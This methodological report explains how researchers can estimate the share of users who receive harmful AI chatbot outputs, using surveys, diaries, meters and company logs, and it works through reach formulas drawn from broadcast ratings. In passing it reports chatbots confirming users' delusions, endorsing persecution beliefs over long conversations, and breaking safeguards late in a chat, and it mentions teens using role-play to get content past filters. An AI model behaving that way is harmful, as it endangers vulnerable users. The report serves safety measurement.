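# Estimating how many users encounter a harmful AI output: panel surveys and passive logging

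## Two ways to count the people affected

A reply from an AI chatbot can do harm, for example by encouraging a user towards self-harm or accusing a real person of a crime that never happened. AI companies, researchers and regulators want to know what share of users receive such a reply in a given week or month. The two basic ways to find out are to ask a sample of users, or to collect records of conversations and count the users affected.

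The two methods have so far produced very different figures. Nearly half of the teenage chatbot users in a 2026 US survey reported at least one harmful interaction, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which draws on the company's stored ChatGPT conversations, estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

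Some of that gap exists because OpenAI counted what users wrote rather than what ChatGPT answered, and because its figures cover users in general while the survey covered teenagers. But the figures differ by a factor of several hundred, and the methods behind them also differ greatly. In this report, an *exposure* is the delivery of a harmful output to a user, whether or not the user noticed it or was hurt by it. A *reported encounter* is a user's statement, in a survey or a diary, that they received such an output.

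### How many users there are

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, based on a survey of 5,119 adults that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran in February 2026. Roughly a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day, and 44% use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Among teenagers, 64% say they use chatbots, but only about half of parents told Pew Research Center (2026) that their teenager does.

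Who counts as a user depends on the definition of "AI system". Six in ten adults in the February survey said they read the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots. Another 10% were not sure whether they had ever read one. These people could receive a harmful output without knowing that an AI system wrote it, and they would then not report it in response to any survey question about AI.

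The companies publish much larger numbers. In early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google announced in August that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. 林 (2026) points out in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* that the two figures are not comparable, because a monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once in the month, while a weekly count is a better indicator of habitual use. Google's figure also excludes the AI mode in its search engine, which has more than a billion monthly users, and the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs.

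A company may count one person as several users. OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that this can happen because of multiple accounts, devices and browser cookies, as Radar Digital noted in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Suppose someone has a work account and a private one, and gets a harmful reply on the private one. A survey would count one affected person, while the company would count two users, one of them affected.

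An error of 0.1 percentage points, trivial in most opinion polling, would matter here because 0.1% of 1.2 billion accounts a week is 1.2 million accounts.

### What each method records

Most serious surveys of this kind use a *panel*, a recruited sample of people or households whom researchers measure repeatedly and weight to represent a population. Pew, for example, mails letters to a random sample of addresses from the US Postal Service's list and invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday. People who join answer surveys until they leave the panel. Because some kinds of people join more readily than others, Pew weights respondents so that the sample matches the adult population on age, education, race, voting and other characteristics.

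Pew approached 5,854 panel members for the February survey, and 87% answered. That was the last of four steps. About 12% of the people Pew originally approached responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active by February. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. Weighting corrects the imbalances that researchers can check against an outside source. Pew weights by how often people use the internet but not by how often they use chatbots, and it has no way to weight by how often a chatbot has given them harmful output.

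The information panel members can give depends on how researchers ask for it. A *recall question* is a survey question about a past period, such as the last seven days. To answer it correctly, a user must have noticed the harmful output, remember it, place it in the right week and be willing to mention it. A *diary* is a record that panel members fill in themselves, at or near the time of each event. Diaries rely less on memory but require more patience. Both methods yield reported encounters, so however the questions are worded, they miss users who did not recognize the harmful output, such as someone who believed a false answer about a medicine.

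A *passive meter* is software or a device that records a panel member's use without relying on memory. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, published in 2026, describes a meter that recorded the keystrokes young people typed into AI apps, which researchers used to work out what the conversations were about. Keystrokes are only the user's half of a conversation, so a meter has to capture the replies as well to count harmful outputs. A meter that does this has a large advantage over any company's records because it can follow the same person across every AI service on the device. It captures nothing on a phone or laptop where the panel member has not installed it, and people who agree to have their conversations recorded may use chatbots differently from everyone else.

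*Operator logs* are the conversations stored by the company that runs the AI system. They contain the exact words of conversations across the whole user base, so they don't rely on users' memories. However, they cover only one company's service and contain little about what happened after the user closed the window. For example, a log can show that ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer, but usually not whether the user took the advice.

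Logs and meters also have a problem that surveys avoid, which is that they don't label which conversations contain a harmful output. There are far too many conversations for people to read, so the labelling is done by a *classifier*, a model that marks each one as harmful or not under a written definition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argued that the job is manageable because a statistic requires only a small sample of conversations and software can do much of the sorting. They did not think software could do all of it. For instance, a model can pick out the conversations about medicine, but an expert still has to judge whether the advice was wrong.

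Classifiers miss some real cases and flag some false ones. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. When only one person in 10,000 is ill, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### How broadcasters came to meter their audiences

Radio and television companies faced a version of this choice for most of the twentieth century, and they tried nearly every method on the list. Their trouble began with an audience that nobody could see. A newspaper had sales records and a theatre had a box office, but as Beville (1988), in *Audience Ratings*, explains, a radio listener left no record of any purchase. Early broadcasters made do with fan mail. The American network NBC received a million letters in 1929 and two million in 1930, which proved that people were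 listening and not much else, because many of the writers only wanted the free sample or signed photograph that a programme had offered. (Anyone tempted to estimate AI harm from the number of user complaints has a similar difficulty.)

In March 1930 the market researcher Archibald Crossley began the first regular ratings survey. Interviewers telephoned households in 50 cities and asked about the previous 24 hours: when the radio was on, who listened, and to which programmes. The method had two weaknesses familiar to anyone who surveys chatbot users. It missed households without telephones, and only 31% of American families had one in the mid-1930s. It also relied on memory, and Crossley's service spent more than a decade trying to shorten the period that people had to remember. By 1936 it was calling at four times of day and asking only about the preceding hours. By 1941 interviewers asked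 about the last two hours, and by 1943 the average gap between listening and interview had fallen to 75 minutes.

A competitor had already removed the delay between listening and being surveyed. From the autumn of 1934, the Clark-Hooper service asked people what they were listening to when the telephone rang. Its ratings tended to be higher than Crossley's. Crossley's side replied that its figures measured "conscious program impressions", which comes close to conceding that some listening left no impression people could report an hour later. The difference between the two services' ratings is an early example of the gap between exposure and reported encounter, and it appeared even with a very short recall period and a subject as harmless as radio comedy.

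Balnaves, O'Regan and Goldsmith (2011), in *Rating the Audience*, trace the methods that came next. Panel members used paper diaries to write down what they listened to and watched. Set meters recorded when a receiver was on and which station it was playing, so they didn't rely on memory, but they did not show whether anyone was in the room, or who. People meters addressed this by giving each member of the household a button to press when they started to watch. The change to people meters came quickly once there was competition. A. C. Nielsen had a monopoly on American network television ratings until 1983, when the British firm AGB proposed a people-meter service with larger samples at a lower price, and by September 1987 both firms were running one nationally. After that came portable meters, which panel members carry and which pick up inaudible codes in the sound of a broadcast. The direct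 predecessor of any meter for AI use is the software that was later installed on panel members' computers to record what they do online.

Broadcasters and advertisers paid for audience measurement because ratings determined the price of 30 seconds of airtime, which programmes survived and often which executives kept their jobs. By Beville's figures, the ratings services cost a little over $160 million a year in the late 1980s, or about two-thirds of one percent of the industry's $25 billion value. Advertisers and their agencies paid only around 15% of that. Media companies paid most of the rest because they needed numbers their customers would believe.

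Jonathan Levy, an economist at the US communications regulator, describes a dispute that followed the introduction of better instruments in his preface to the book by Balnaves and colleagues. When the ratings company Arbitron replaced diaries with portable meters in several large American radio markets, measured listening to stations aimed at Black and Hispanic audiences often fell sharply. Arbitron maintained that the meter was more accurate than the diary. The station owners replied that the meter panels included too few minority listeners and too few households with only mobile phones, and that the samples were smaller because meters cost more than diaries. Both sides could have been right, since using a more accurate device on a less representative sample can raise or lower an estimate. They settled in April 2010, after a member of Congress mediated, and Arbitron agreed to enlarge and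 rebalance its samples.

### Where the comparison is weaker

A broadcast is the same for everyone who receives it. Stations gave the ratings companies their schedules, so a meter had to record only the station and the time, and a clerk could look up the programme. Beville thought this was a large part of why broadcast audiences were comparatively easy to measure. AI output has no schedule, because the system writes each reply for one user. Two people who ask about the same medicine may get different answers, so the only way to learn what a user received is to read the conversation. This raises a privacy concern that recording television channels hardly raised. It also sets AI apart from social media, where much of the harmful content is public and outside researchers can study it.

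Even after opening a conversation, someone has to judge whether the output was harmful, a step Nielsen did not need when identifying programmes. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies to users in distress as desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

Rare outputs are even harder to measure. The most popular radio show of 1931 had a rating of 38, and a sample of a few thousand homes can measure an audience that large quite well. Pew's February survey included 2,605 chatbot users, a respectable sample for a poll. If a harmful output reached one user in a thousand during the period, two or three of those respondents would have received it, and a few careless answers from the other 2,600 would double the estimate.

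The largest difference may be money. Broadcasters paid to measure their audiences because a credible number helped them sell airtime. A count of harmful outputs wouldn't help AI companies sell anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to resist publishing one, partly because it could damage their reputations and perhaps expose them to lawsuits.

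## Deciding what to count, and turning a share of conversations into a share of users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly one in 1,300 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude has serious potential to distort the user's view of reality. That figure is a *rate*, the share of messages or conversations that contain a harmful output. A regulator will usually want the *reach*, the share of users with at least one exposure in a stated period. Converting a rate into reach requires deciding exactly what to count and then working out whether the harmful replies go to many users or to the same few.

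### Which replies count as harmful

Sharma and colleagues graded conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a mild case of what they call reality distortion, Claude lets a small factual error pass, such as a mistaken statistic. In a moderate case it goes along with a questionable belief, and in a severe case it confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information. The 1-in-1,300 figure covers only severe cases. If moderate cases and two other categories of harm are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle qualify.

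Those two other categories show how easily a definition can end up describing the user instead of the output. They cover users who hand over their moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude, and the severe level in both is defined by what the user does, such as systematically relying on Claude for moral judgments. That may well be worth measuring, but it is an exposure only if Claude also wrote something harmful.

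The count also depends on who judges the replies. In a survey the judge is the user, who may object to a reply that a clinician would approve of, or be grateful for one that a clinician would find alarming. Sharma and colleagues used another Claude model, and over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade. But a model that graded every moderate case as severe would also meet that standard, while greatly overcounting severe cases.

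An exposure counts whether or not it harmed the user, and harm would be much harder to count. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound, because someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never return to the chat to say so.

Researchers also need a rule for when an output counts as delivered. Online advertisers don't count every video ad that a server sends. *Anatomy of Reach in Video Advertising* (2025), a guide from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, gives the example of requiring half the pixels to be on screen for at least one second. A chatbot's dangerous sentence may come at the end of a long answer, and the company's server stores the whole answer even if the user stopped reading halfway.

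### A distressed user and a harmful reply

Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300 Claude conversations, roughly four times as often as severe reality distortion. Vulnerability describes the user's state rather than the quality of the reply. A person in crisis may get an excellent reply, and harmful outputs such as a wrong medicine dose may also reach people who are calm.

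OpenAI's figure for users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% a week, can't be turned into a count of harmful replies without the failure rate in ordinary traffic. OpenAI doesn't give that rate, reporting only that replies falling short of its standards became about 65% less common. It does report that the new model behaved as intended 91% of the time on a test set of conversations about self-harm and suicide. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Taking 9% of 0.15%, which gives about one user in 7,400 each week, is therefore not a sound estimate of how many users get a bad reply.

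Counting conversations with a distressed user wouldn't show how many contain a harmful reply either, because the quality of the replies can change partway through. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but may give an answer that breaks its safeguards after many more messages. A reviewer who read only the opening exchange would wrongly classify that conversation as safe.

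### The unit, the period and the population

The smallest unit to count is a single message, but one message often gives too little context to identify harm. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread over several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation. A reply such as "Yes, that makes sense" is harmful only in context, for example after forty messages in which a user claims that the neighbours work for the secret service. Sharma and colleagues found similar conversations, in which Claude endorsed a user's account of persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges or more.

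If the unit is the conversation, one with several bad replies counts once, the same as one with a single bad reply. It is also unclear where a conversation ends, since some people open a new chat for every question and others keep one going for months. Website owners have a similar difficulty with visits. IAB's *Audience Reach Measurement Guidelines* (2013) let them close a visit after a period of inactivity, such as 30 minutes, provided they disclose the rule. Counting users removes this ambiguity but requires linking all of a person's conversations.

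A reach figure has to state its period because reach grows with time. Television advertisers generally state reach over four weeks and radio stations over one, according to Webster and Lichty's *Ratings Analysis* (1991). Each person counts only once in a period, whatever its length. The 2013 guidelines forbid a website from reporting the average of its daily visitor counts over a week as its unique users for that week.

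A longer period also adds less frequent users to the denominator. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month counts as a user every month but in only about one week in four, so weekly figures cover a more habitual group than yearly figures do.

The population can be accounts, people who use the service, or everyone in a country. About half of American adults use chatbots, so an output that reaches 2% of adult users reaches about 1% of all adults. If the concern is about minors, they need a separate figure, which requires knowing users' ages. A 14-year-old who borrows a parent's account will look like an adult in the company's records.

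A definition that settles all of this is rather long, such as "the share of people aged 13 to 17 who used ChatGPT in March and received at least one reply that encouraged self-harm, as judged by a clinician reading the whole conversation against a written standard." Changing any part of that definition may change the percentage.

### If every conversation carries the same risk

Let p be the chance that a conversation contains a harmful output, and n the number of conversations a user has in the period. The chance of getting through one conversation without an exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)^n. Everyone else has at least one exposure, so:

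reach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 1 in 1,300 and each user has 20 conversations a week. Then 1.5% of users are exposed at least once in a given week. Over a year, n is 1,040 and reach is 55%.

Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would have given 79%, and multiplying it by 66 would have given more than 100%. Multiplication overstates the share of users affected because it counts the same person again each week they are exposed.

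The formula also assumes that everyone has the same number of conversations and runs the same risk in each. An example from television shows how large the resulting error can be. In October 1988, Miller High Life beer ran 22 network commercials, each seen by an average of 10.6% of American television households. If every household had been equally likely to see each one, more than 90% would have seen at least one. Nielsen's figures, reproduced by Webster and Lichty, put the share at 66%. Households that watched a lot of television saw the advertisement repeatedly, while many that watched little never saw it.

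The same is likely true of chatbots. In the Claude data, under 1% of conversations about software development had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with the 8% for relationships and lifestyle. Someone who has 20 conversations a week about code therefore runs a lower risk than someone who has 20 about a collapsing marriage. Sharma and colleagues also found that users most often sought out the distortions and built on them, so a person who has had one such conversation is probably more likely than average to have another.

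### If a few users receive most of the harmful replies

In advertising, reach multiplied by frequency (the average number of exposures among the people reached) equals the average number of exposures per person in the whole population. In the example, users average 0.8 exposures a year (1,040 conversations divided by 1,300). You can't tell from this average whether 80% of users had one exposure each or 4% had twenty each. Panaggio and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction and Optimal Scheduling of Advertisements in Linear Television*, make the same point about commercials. To calculate reach, one has to know how far the audiences of different time slots overlap, as well as the size of each audience.

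When the overlap is unknown, researchers often assume it follows a particular distribution, most commonly the negative binomial, which Ehrenberg (1988) used in *Repeat-Buying* to describe how often households buy a brand. This distribution assumes that each person's events occur at random around a long-run average per period. It also assumes that these averages vary between people according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can describe a population where most averages are near zero and a few are very high.

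A user whose average is μ exposures per period has none at all with probability e^(−μ). Averaging that over everyone, with m as the mean number of exposures per user and k as the shape of the gamma curve, gives (1 + m/k)^(−k) as the share of users with no exposure. Therefore:

reach = 1 − (1 + m/k)^(−k)

A small k means that exposures are concentrated among a few users. As k grows, users become more alike in risk, and for rare events the result approaches the equal-risk formula. For a period T times as long, m becomes Tm and k stays the same.

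Ehrenberg's earliest published example covers 2,000 households over 26 weeks. They bought a certain product an average of 0.64 times each. If all households had been equally likely to buy it, about 47% would have done so at least once, but only 19.4% did, which corresponds to a k of 0.115. Ehrenberg fitted the model to the average and the share of buyers, then checked its other predictions. It predicted that 157 households would buy exactly once and 74 twice; the actual numbers were 164 and 71. The formula for longer periods also did well. For the most popular of 14 brands and pack sizes, the share of households buying less than doubled, from 22% in four weeks to 40% in 24 weeks, and the model had predicted 41%.

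The table applies the formulas to the chatbot example. The conversation rate is 1 in 1,300 in every row, with an average of 20 conversations a week.

| How risk is spread | Reach in one week | Reach in four weeks | Reach in one year | Exposures per affected user in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all users | 1.5% | 6.0% | 55% | 1.5 |
| k = 0.115, as in Ehrenberg's example | 1.4% | 4.8% | 21% | 3.8 |
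| k = 0.01 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19 |

Among a million users, the first row means about 551,000 people affected in a year and the last row about 43,000, though both have 800,000 harmful conversations. The two cases call for quite different responses, since a company could try to identify and help 43,000 people who have 19 harmful conversations each. But the number of people affected in a single week differs by less than a factor of two, so it is hard to tell from weekly data which case is closer to the truth. Multiplying the last row's weekly 0.9% by 52 would give 48% for the year, about eleven times too high.

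The k of 0.01 is only an illustration. Estimating the real value requires the average number of exposures per user and the share of users with at least one exposure, both for the same period. Ehrenberg solved for k from those two numbers. *Estimating reach curves from one data point* (Goerg, 2014) describes another method, which recovers a whole reach curve from a single pair of totals, impressions and people reached. An AI company could therefore let outsiders estimate how concentrated exposures are among users by publishing two numbers instead of one. OpenAI publishes both shares of users and shares of messages for signs of distress, but not for harmful replies.

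Broadcast researchers have used such models for decades, mainly to predict how many people an advertising schedule will reach before anyone buys it. *An international model for the prediction of television coverage and frequency distribution* describes one, completed by the agency JWT in 1971, that predicted the full pattern of exposure from total ratings alone. The paper suggests that a country with such a formula might not need the expense of continuous panels and meters. For radio, *Four week radio survey* reports negative binomial models that worked over 52 weeks, and Ipsos (2012) describes fitting the same distribution to audience surveys to get reach and frequency.

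The yearly figures should be treated with caution because Ehrenberg's method makes two assumptions that may not hold. It assumes there is no trend, but AI companies replace their models several times a year, and the new model may be better or worse. It also assumes that each person's average stays constant. *A Nonstationary Model of Binary Choice Applied to Media Exposure* found that a model closely related to the negative binomial fitted media audiences very well but made consistent errors in long-term projections. The paper attributes these errors to changes in individuals' chances of exposure.

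This effect could be large for chatbots. Someone may be at high risk during a divorce in March and at almost none by September, when someone else is at high risk. If high risk moved to a new random set of users every week, the 0.9% weekly reach in the last row would grow to 38% in a year instead of 4.3%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and following the same users for the whole year would show where.

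### Accounts, devices and people

Following the same users is hard because a company's records consist of accounts and devices rather than people. Website owners had this problem first, and for about a decade they counted "unique visitors" by counting cookies, the small identifiers that a site stores in a browser. Tow Center's *The controversy over “unique visitors”* explains that this count was too high when one person used several computers and too low when several people shared one.

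The industry responded by separating machine-based measures (cookies, browsers and devices) from people-based ones. Under the 2013 guidelines, a company may not present a machine-based measure as a people-based one. It can report "unique users" only if a reasonable proportion of the underlying data comes directly from people, for example through registration. Registration has known faults too, since people may register more than once or use someone else's registration when it is convenient.

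Duplicate accounts lower the measured percentage of users affected and shared accounts raise it, even though no person's risk changes. In the equal-risk example, each person has a 1.5% chance of an exposure per week. Someone who splits 20 conversations a week evenly between two accounts appears as two users with a 0.8% chance each. A family of four that has 80 conversations a week on one account appears as a single user with a 6% chance.

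Logged-out users are even harder to count, particularly over long periods. A company can't tell whether a browser with a new cookie belongs to a new person or to someone who deleted their old one. A person who deletes their cookies every month could appear as twelve users in a year, eleven of whom might have no recorded exposure. The share of users affected would then look too low, and repeated exposures of one person would look like single exposures of several people.

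Some people use more than one company's chatbot. Someone who has 20 conversations a week with ChatGPT and another 20 with Gemini has a weekly risk of 3.0% if both carry the same rate, but each company can count only the conversations on its own chatbot. Adding the two companies' totals of affected users would double-count people affected on both. Advertisers have the same problem. A person who sees the same advertisement on a phone, a computer and a television counts three times in what IAB calls gross reach. Large platforms can remove such duplicates among their own logged-in users, but the industry still has no widely adopted way to do it across companies. Statistical models can fill part of the gap. *Modeling Page Views Across Multiple Websites* extends the negative binomial to several sites with overlapping audiences and tests it on nearly 3,000 internet advertising schedules.

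The IAB guidelines recommend converting a count of machines into a count of people by periodically studying a random sample of users to find out how many browsers each person uses and where. An AI company could similarly ask a random sample of account holders how many accounts they have, who else uses those accounts, and which other chatbots they talk to.

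## Asking a sample of users

The share of young chatbot users in the United States who report a bad encounter ranges from 17% to 47%, and much of that variation comes from whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

### Where the sample comes from

A sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw a sample. In a probability panel such as Pew's, every address on the list has a known chance of selection. Members of an opt-in panel sign up themselves, often in return for small rewards. Recruiting them is quick and cheap, but nobody can calculate how likely a given person was to join, so the usual margin of error has no firm basis.

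Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, combined a probability sample with an opt-in sample for Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of media. Of their 1,060 respondents aged 13 to 17, 719 came from a probability panel and 341 from an opt-in provider. The cumulative response rate was 10.3% for the panel group, and no such rate exists for the opt-in group. The polling organisation NORC adjusted the opt-in group's weights to match the population on characteristics related to the survey questions. This adjustment works only if teenagers who sign up for surveys have the same experiences with AI as similar teenagers who don't.

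An AI company can also sample its own users and ask them a question inside the app, as Meta has done with Instagram users. This method can reach people who would never join a panel, but it misses those who quit the service after a bad experience.

Estimating the reach of rare outputs requires a far larger sample than Pew's. To estimate a reach of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, researchers would need a simple random sample of about 15,000 users. To find that many users, they would have to question more than 30,000 adults. Estimating reach separately for each product is even harder. Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of American adults use Claude and 3% use Character.ai, so their sample of 5,119 would contain about 300 Claude users and 150 Character.ai users.

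### Who counts as a user

The next step is to screen out people who don't use the system. Naming products helps, because someone who talks to My AI inside Snapchat may not think of it as a chatbot. In a RAND survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, described in AJMC (2026), researchers told respondents that My AI, ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI all count as chatbots.

A loose definition can make a survey overcount users. Robb and Mann asked teenagers about "AI companions", which they described as digital friends or characters, and 72% said they had used one. That share should not be higher than the share who have used any conversational chatbot, yet Florida Atlantic University and the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire put the latter at only 60.2% in their survey of teenagers, and Pew put it at 64%. Robb and Mann's definition included ChatGPT when used as a companion, and they acknowledge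 that some respondents may have counted ordinary homework help.

The harm figure could also be too low if some teenagers counted homework help from ChatGPT as using a companion. Among the 758 teenagers who said they had used a companion, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did. If a third of the 758 had only used ChatGPT for homework, and none of those had felt uncomfortable, the share among actual companion users would be 51%.

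Changing the screening question between surveys causes a similar problem. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. It changed the question in 2026, so some of the reported growth in use, from 33% to 49% of adults, may come from the wording. If different people pass the screen, the percentage reporting harm can change even when the chatbots' behavior hasn't.

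The screening question should also cover the same period as the harm question. If the harm question is about last week, the denominator should not include someone who only tried ChatGPT once in 2024.

### Naming the behaviour

A question about "harmful" replies leaves each respondent to decide what harm means. A better question describes what the chatbot did, for example "Did a chatbot encourage you to hurt yourself?"

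Robb and Mann asked about feeling uncomfortable instead. They point out that teenagers may not recognize inappropriate content as a problem, or may have come to see it as normal, so a teenager who is comfortable with dangerous advice would answer no. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) used a somewhat more concrete question, about whether a chatbot had ever said or shown something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Of 823 chatbot users aged 9 to 17, 17% said yes.

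The Florida Atlantic researchers, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, went furthest and asked about 13 types of harmful or unsafe interaction. A list like this reminds people of things they would not have thought of, but the total is hard to interpret because the 47.1% who reported at least one type include people with very different experiences. A regulator would want to know separately that 32.3% said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable and that 13.0% reported exposure to suicidal messages, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*.

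Even a specific survey item can be ambiguous. In the abstract, 17.1% of respondents "received false information". In the university's account, the same 17% said a chatbot had shared false information *about them*. Almost every regular user has received a false answer, while false claims about the user must be much rarer. According to the abstract, chatbots also encouraged 18.7% of respondents to act unethically or illegally. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, interprets this figure as the share of teenagers who used role-play to get such content past a chatbot's filters. A follow-up question, "Had you asked for it?", would distinguish unprompted encouragement from content the user requested.

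Testing the questions on a few people first can catch some of these problems. Before the 2026 Common Sense survey, the polling company SSRS interviewed six children about the draft questionnaire and then clarified some of the questions and answer options.

### The period and the number of times

Both Common Sense surveys asked whether something had *ever* happened, so the answers can't be converted into the share of users who encounter harm in a given week or month. People who have used chatbots for longer are also more likely to report harm, because they have had more time to encounter it.

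In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 482 adolescents aged 13 to 17 between February and December 2025 through the Understanding America Study, a probability panel. In the past four weeks, 9.6% had encountered content encouraging self-harm online, against 5.1% offline, and 13.5% had received or seen unwanted sexual images online, against 2.0% offline. The survey covered 20 online platforms, and the examples they give are social networks and communication services such as TikTok, Instagram and email. The results therefore can't be used as an estimate for chatbots, but a chatbot survey could copy the design. Asking about each service separately shows where people encounter harmful content, and asking about offline experiences shows how much of it they would encounter anyway.

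The University of Southern California's Neely Center uses the same panel to ask adults about social media. Users of each service say whether, in the past 28 days, they "personally witnessed or experienced something that affected you negatively" on it. A second question covers content they consider bad for the world. In *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, Motyl reports that 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users had seen such content in the latest of six survey waves, which ended in January 2025. The ranking of services stayed fairly stable over the six waves, which is reassuring about the method. Small changes are hard to detect, though. Even a 7.9-point rise in the share of Nextdoor users who had learned something useful there was within the margin of error. The centre also has an AI index, which tracks how people use AI systems and their good and bad experiences with them.

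A longer recall period catches more cases but relies more on people's memories. If 1% of users receive a harmful output each week, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten who received one in the past seven days and up to 40 who received one in the past four weeks. A seven-day period suits minor events that people soon forget, while a month or longer is probably reasonable for something as memorable as encouragement to commit suicide.

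| Survey | Respondents | Question | Period | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Atlantic University | Chatbot users aged 13–17 | Any of 13 harmful or unsafe experiences | Not given in the abstract | 47.1% |
| Robb and Mann | 758 companion users aged 13–17 | Felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | Ever | 34% |
| Common Sense Media | 823 chatbot users aged 9–17 | Chatbot said or showed something not okay or not meant for their age | Ever | 17% |
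| Lee and colleagues | 482 adolescents aged 13–17 | Content encouraging self-harm, online | Past four weeks | 9.6% |

The survey should then ask anyone who says yes how often it happened. Of Robb and Mann's 34%, 19 points came from teenagers who had felt uncomfortable once or twice, 9 from those who answered "occasionally" and 6 from those who answered "frequently". "Occasionally" might mean three times or thirty, so numerical answer options are better.

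Even a rough count helps in estimating how unevenly encounters are spread across users. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 77% said it had never happened, 9% said once and 8% said more than once, with the rest declining to say. Under the negative binomial model, those shares imply a k of about 0.17 and an average of about two encounters per affected child. A small k means that a few users have most of the exposures. Part of this concentration must come from differences in how long each child had been using chatbots. Asking about the past month instead would remove most of the effect of those differences.

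### Weighting the answers

NORC weighted the answers by raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches census figures on each characteristic in turn. For the 2025 companion survey, the characteristics were age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, and the education of the teenager's parents.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error for all 1,060 respondents was 4.2 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 540 would give.

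Like Pew's, these weights leave out chatbot use, so the survey will overstate reach if heavy users are more willing to join an online panel. If AI companies published how many conversations their users have in a week, broken down by age and country, researchers could ask respondents the same question and weight the sample to match.

### Surveying children

Children usually enter a probability sample through their parents. For the 2026 Common Sense survey, SSRS invited adult panel members with a child aged 9 to 17 at home. It required the parent's consent and told parents with several eligible children to pick the one with the most recent birthday. This rule, if followed, keeps parents from choosing the child who is most enthusiastic about AI. Both parent and child received payment.

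Requiring parental consent leaves some children out of the sample, and weighting can't easily correct for their absence. Parents who refuse may be stricter about technology than average, or they may know that their child has had a bad experience. Children who do take part may also hold back if they fear that a parent will read their answers. Of the children who had seen something inappropriate, 33% told a trusted adult the last time it happened and 53% did not. Asking parents instead of children would therefore miss many cases.

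Children should be able to decline to answer, but researchers then have to report how many did. In this survey, 6% preferred not to say whether a chatbot had shown them something inappropriate. If all of them had seen something, the true figure would be 23% instead of 17%.

Researchers also need a plan for when a child reports that a chatbot encouraged suicide. In an anonymous survey they can't contact the child afterwards, so the safest course is to show every respondent a crisis line number. In a panel they can follow up, but they should explain beforehand when they would break confidentiality.

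### When to use a diary

A diary or a short daily survey prompt works better than a single recall question when encounters are frequent and easily forgotten. Few people could say on Sunday how many wrong answers they had received since Monday. A diary is also better when the exact reply matters. Chatbots normally keep a conversation history, so a panel member can copy the reply into the diary for someone else to judge.

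A daily diary is an inefficient way to study rare outputs because most answers will be "no." If 1% of users encounter the output in a given week, a researcher following 1,000 users would send 7,000 daily prompts to find about ten affected people.

Drop-out adds to the cost of a daily survey. If each person has a 90% chance of answering on any given day, only about 48% will complete all seven days. If 3% of the remaining participants quit each day, about 43% are left after four weeks. These losses may also bias the estimate, because someone who has had an upsetting conversation may be the least willing to fill in a form that evening. Daily questions can also change behaviour, since a person who expects them may start looking for bad replies or try to provoke one.

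A sensible compromise is to ask everyone the recall question and have a random tenth of the sample also keep a diary for one week. The diary group should be small enough for researchers to pay its members properly and remind them when they forget to fill it in.

### What the 47.1% is a percentage of

Florida Atlantic University uses two different denominators in reporting its survey. It describes the harmful experiences as affecting nearly half of *users* in its summary, but 47.1% of "the teens surveyed" in a later passage. Gallagher, writing for the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, reports the figure as a share of users.

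Of the 3,466 teenagers in the sample, 60.2%, or about 2,090, had used a chatbot. If the 47.1% who reported a harmful experience are a share of users, they number about 980, or 28% of the whole sample. If they are a share of the whole sample, they number about 1,630, or 78% of users.

The harm percentages are much more likely to be shares of chatbot users than of the whole sample. The same abstract lists entertainment (85%) and advice (65.6%) as reasons for using chatbots. Both figures exceed the 60.2% who had used a chatbot at all, so they must be shares of users.

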